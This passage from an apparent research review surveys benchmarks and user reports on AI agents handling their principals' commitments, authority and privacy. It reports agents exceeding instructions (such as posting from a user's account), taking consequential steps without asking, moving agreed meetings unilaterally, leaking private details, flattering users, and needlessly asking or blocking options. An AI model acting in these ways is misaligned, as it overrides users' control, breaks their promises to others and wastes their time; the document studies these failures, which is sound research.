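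Commitments are less clear-cut than physical obstacles like a heavy couch, so test cases about them need careful checking. A designer could show one group of people the whole inbox and calendar and ask whether they would book the train, avoid it or check with the principal first. If most of them miss the dinner that conflicts with the train, it is too well hidden. A second group could see only the relevant email and judge what the principal would expect. They don't have to share the commitment, since someone who flies every week can still agree that a person who has given up flying would be annoyed to receive a plane ticket.

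A test designer needs enough raters to tell whether people share an expectation. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts check that each unstated requirement reflected shared expectations, and kept only scenarios with unanimous support. If the public were evenly split on a scenario, two randomly chosen people would both approve it a quarter of the time. If the designer required 16 of 20 people to agree, an evenly split scenario would pass about 0.6% of the time, and one that nine in ten people supported would pass about 96% of the time. Scenarios that divide people are worth keeping in a separate set, because an assistant should usually ask in those cases.

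### What users complain about

Reports from people who use agents could show which failures happen outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model helped sort the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The researchers defined 23 categories of failure. In 498 cases (7.5%), an agent acted outside the scope of its task, which the paper calls unsanctioned scope expansion. In another 276 (4.2%), an agent took a consequential step without asking. Only 81 (1.2%) were over-escalation, in which an agent asked for permission it didn't need.

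People choose what to post and may not think needless questions are worth a complaint, so agents do not necessarily overstep six times as often as they ask needlessly. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. How often a failure appeared on Reddit also had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it.

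Asking people to remember failures isn't reliable either. Only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure unprompted. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it before being asked. A developer who wants to know how often an assistant breaches commitments should therefore ask about particular events, such as whether anything it booked last month clashed with an existing plan. To learn how often it clogs, the developer would have to show principals the options the assistant excluded.

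None of the 23 categories covers conflicts with the user's existing commitments. An agent that books the requested train at the same time as the dinner hasn't exceeded its task. The communities also mostly discuss coding, where a user's dinners and family budgets seldom matter. The data therefore show that people object when agents exceed their authority, but not how often agents breach commitments.

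### Agents that exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal had asked. For each case, they wrote a contract that stated the instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and the actions that would exceed the instruction. In one case, a principal asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted a reply from the principal's account. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Before using a task, they checked that an agent could finish it without overstepping and that overstepping was also possible, and a test of commitments needs the same check.

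The tests covered four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and with three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning didn't help overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a tempting item next to the one they needed, than under malicious instructions planted by a third party (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents were not significantly more or less likely to overstep when doing so would cause direct harm.

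Agents that asked their principal something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask, and more careful agents may both ask more often and overstep less.

The results are good evidence that assistants don't reliably keep to limits on their authority when those limits are expressed in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues also say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the assistant to go beyond what they authorised in one of them. The rate in practice is likely to be lower, because every task in the benchmark contains a temptation to overstep and most everyday requests probably don't.

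The benchmark doesn't measure either rate for commitments. Its boundaries come from the instruction, while a dinner promise sets a boundary that the instruction doesn't mention. It also has no matched tasks in which the principal has authorised the extra action, so an agent that never posts to a forum would look perfect even if it also failed to post when asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a related set of coding tests, runs 76 scenarios with both a longer and a shorter statement of what the user has consented to, to see whether the difference changes how often agents overreach. Test designers could vary a principal's commitments in the same way.

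### Whether scheduling agents reveal why a time is taken

An assistant can respect a commitment and still reveal private details about it. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having five agents arrange five meetings by exchanging messages, with three agents attending each meeting. Each agent could see only its own calendar of 16 slots. Some entries were fixed and others could be moved for a penalty, and each came with a private reason, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. The agents needed to share when they were free, but not these reasons.

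In the main set of 90 tasks, with seven models, no agent revealed a private reason. In an earlier set of 504 games, including some where one agent probed the others for information, the researchers found 35 leaks in 36,858 messages, or about one in 1,050. They searched for these leaks with 27 keywords, so they may have missed reasons that were worded differently. The agents also had instructions not to share details of their calendar entries with people outside a meeting. The results therefore show that models can follow such a rule, but are weaker evidence of what an assistant does without one.

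The agents were much less careful with other information. In the earlier games, they passed on a third agent's availability 6,971 times. In 74 cases, an agent moved a meeting it had already agreed to without arranging the change with the other participants, which is the kind of broken promise a filter should prevent.

Saying too little also caused problems. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own constraints or inconvenience in 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. When some entries were harder to move than others, it divided the inconvenience least fairly, probably because its partners couldn't tell which of its entries were hard to move. An assistant can avoid this by saying "Thursday would be very difficult" without explaining why.

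### What current benchmarks leave out

Another recent benchmark, *iPrefBench* (2026), gives agents on a phone requests that omit details. It tests whether they can tell which details they can infer from the user's history and which they can learn only by asking. The table compares it with five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it plants | Can the assistant find it? | May it ask the principal? | Does over-blocking count against it? |
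|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Intelligence, by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Requirements most users would leave unsaid | Yes, by exploring the phone | No | Partly, because required steps must happen |
| PACE, by Kim and colleagues | Facts about a person that conflict with a request | Yes, among about 2,000 stored facts | No, it only gives a verdict | Yes, through harmless requests |
| CalConflictBench, by Li and colleagues | Rules about which events take priority | Yes, from past decisions | No | Partly, because it must accept one event |
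| *iPrefBench* | Details that a request omits | Some from history, others only by asking | Yes | Partly, because it must complete the task |
| AuthorizationBench, by Zhang and colleagues | Actions beyond the instruction | Yes, from the instruction and its context | Yes | Partly, because unfinished tasks are reported |
| CalBench, by Zou and colleagues | Fixed and movable calendar entries | It sees its own calendar from the start | No, only other agents | Partly, because unscheduled meetings count |

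PACE comes closest to measuring leaks and clogs, but it has a model give a verdict instead of letting it act, so it can't show whether an assistant would check unprompted. None of the six appears to combine a commitment the assistant has to find, a chance to ask, and a matched version without the commitment. Some safety benchmarks penalise needless refusals. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), for example, includes scenarios where the right response is to proceed, such as undoing a software change with prior approval. But these benchmarks test whether an action is safe or authorised, not whether it fits the principal's other plans. The memory benchmarks described earlier test whether an agent uses a person's latest circumstances, but they don't count harmless options the agent blocks because of an old commitment.

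Existing tests leave out the principal's loyalties to others altogether. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) scores an agent's "loyalty" to the person it negotiates for, which means never accepting terms worse than that person's limit. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tests whether agents can deliver what they themselves promise, not whether they respect their principal's promises.

A test of loyalty could use a principal whose brother runs a catering firm. In one version, she has promised him first refusal on her party, and in another she has told him that she will use someone else this time. The assistant is too lax if it books a competitor in the first version before he has answered, and too strict if it insists on his firm in the second. A third version, in which he has already declined, would show whether the assistant mistakes first refusal for an exclusive right.

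Benchmarks with budgets have a similar gap. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gives agents a limited budget for their own tools and models, and *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can predict how much of a budget they will need to finish a task. In both, the agent's own work uses up the budget, so neither tests whether an agent leaves alone money that its principal has set aside. The café owner's £410 grinder would make a good pair of test cases for this. In one version, an email shows that she has put £250 aside to service the coffee machine, which leaves too little for the grinder. In the other, the email shows that the service is free under warranty, so the assistant should buy the grinder.

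### Simulated users, model graders and old scores

Most of these tests replace the principal with a program, which is often more consistent than a person. In AuthorizationBench, the simulated user has a fixed intention, replies whenever an agent contacts it, and refuses any proposal that goes beyond the instruction. Real people are sometimes asleep when an agent contacts them, and Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. If an assistant asked about 100 trains that clash with the user's commitments, a scripted user would refuse them all, but people like Yan's participants might approve about 43. Simulated users probably make asking look more effective than it is, so a sample of scenarios should use real people with their own plans.

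Using language models as graders causes a different problem. AuthorizationBench used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether agents had overstepped, and a person who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with 97. In one of the disagreements, an agent had permission to send a booking agent the dates of some shows and also sent the venues and ticket types. An error rate of 3% is tolerable when a fifth of runs contain a violation. In ordinary use, with 15 breaches per 1,000 requests, a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of the requests without a breach would report about 30 false breaches, twice the number of real ones.

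It is better to grade with ordinary code wherever possible. *Overeager Coding Agents* reaches its main verdicts by applying fixed rules to a record of what the agent did, without a language model. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise for cases that need interpretation, such as the tiramisu and the promise to the roaster. Where its rules can't settle whether a refusal was justified, a model grader decides and must use only the evidence provided.

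Scores also go out of date quickly, though unevenly. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models no longer went ahead when a search revealed a second record, but still nearly always did when nothing hinted that one existed. An old score may greatly understate how well newer models respect one kind of commitment and still be accurate for another.

The way designers choose scenarios can make scores go out of date sooner. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every scenario that all the leading models passed, so their scores partly reflect what was difficult for the models of early 2026. *The Model Says Walk* fixed each batch of pairs before running any model on it, which makes later comparisons fairer. Developers may train on published pairs, so a designer should hold some back and change the names, times and places in the rest.

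Developers also need to test the whole assistant, not just the model inside it. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions in 13.5% of runs with one harness and 18.9% with another. A developer who changes the harness should measure the leak and clog rates again, even if the model stays the same.
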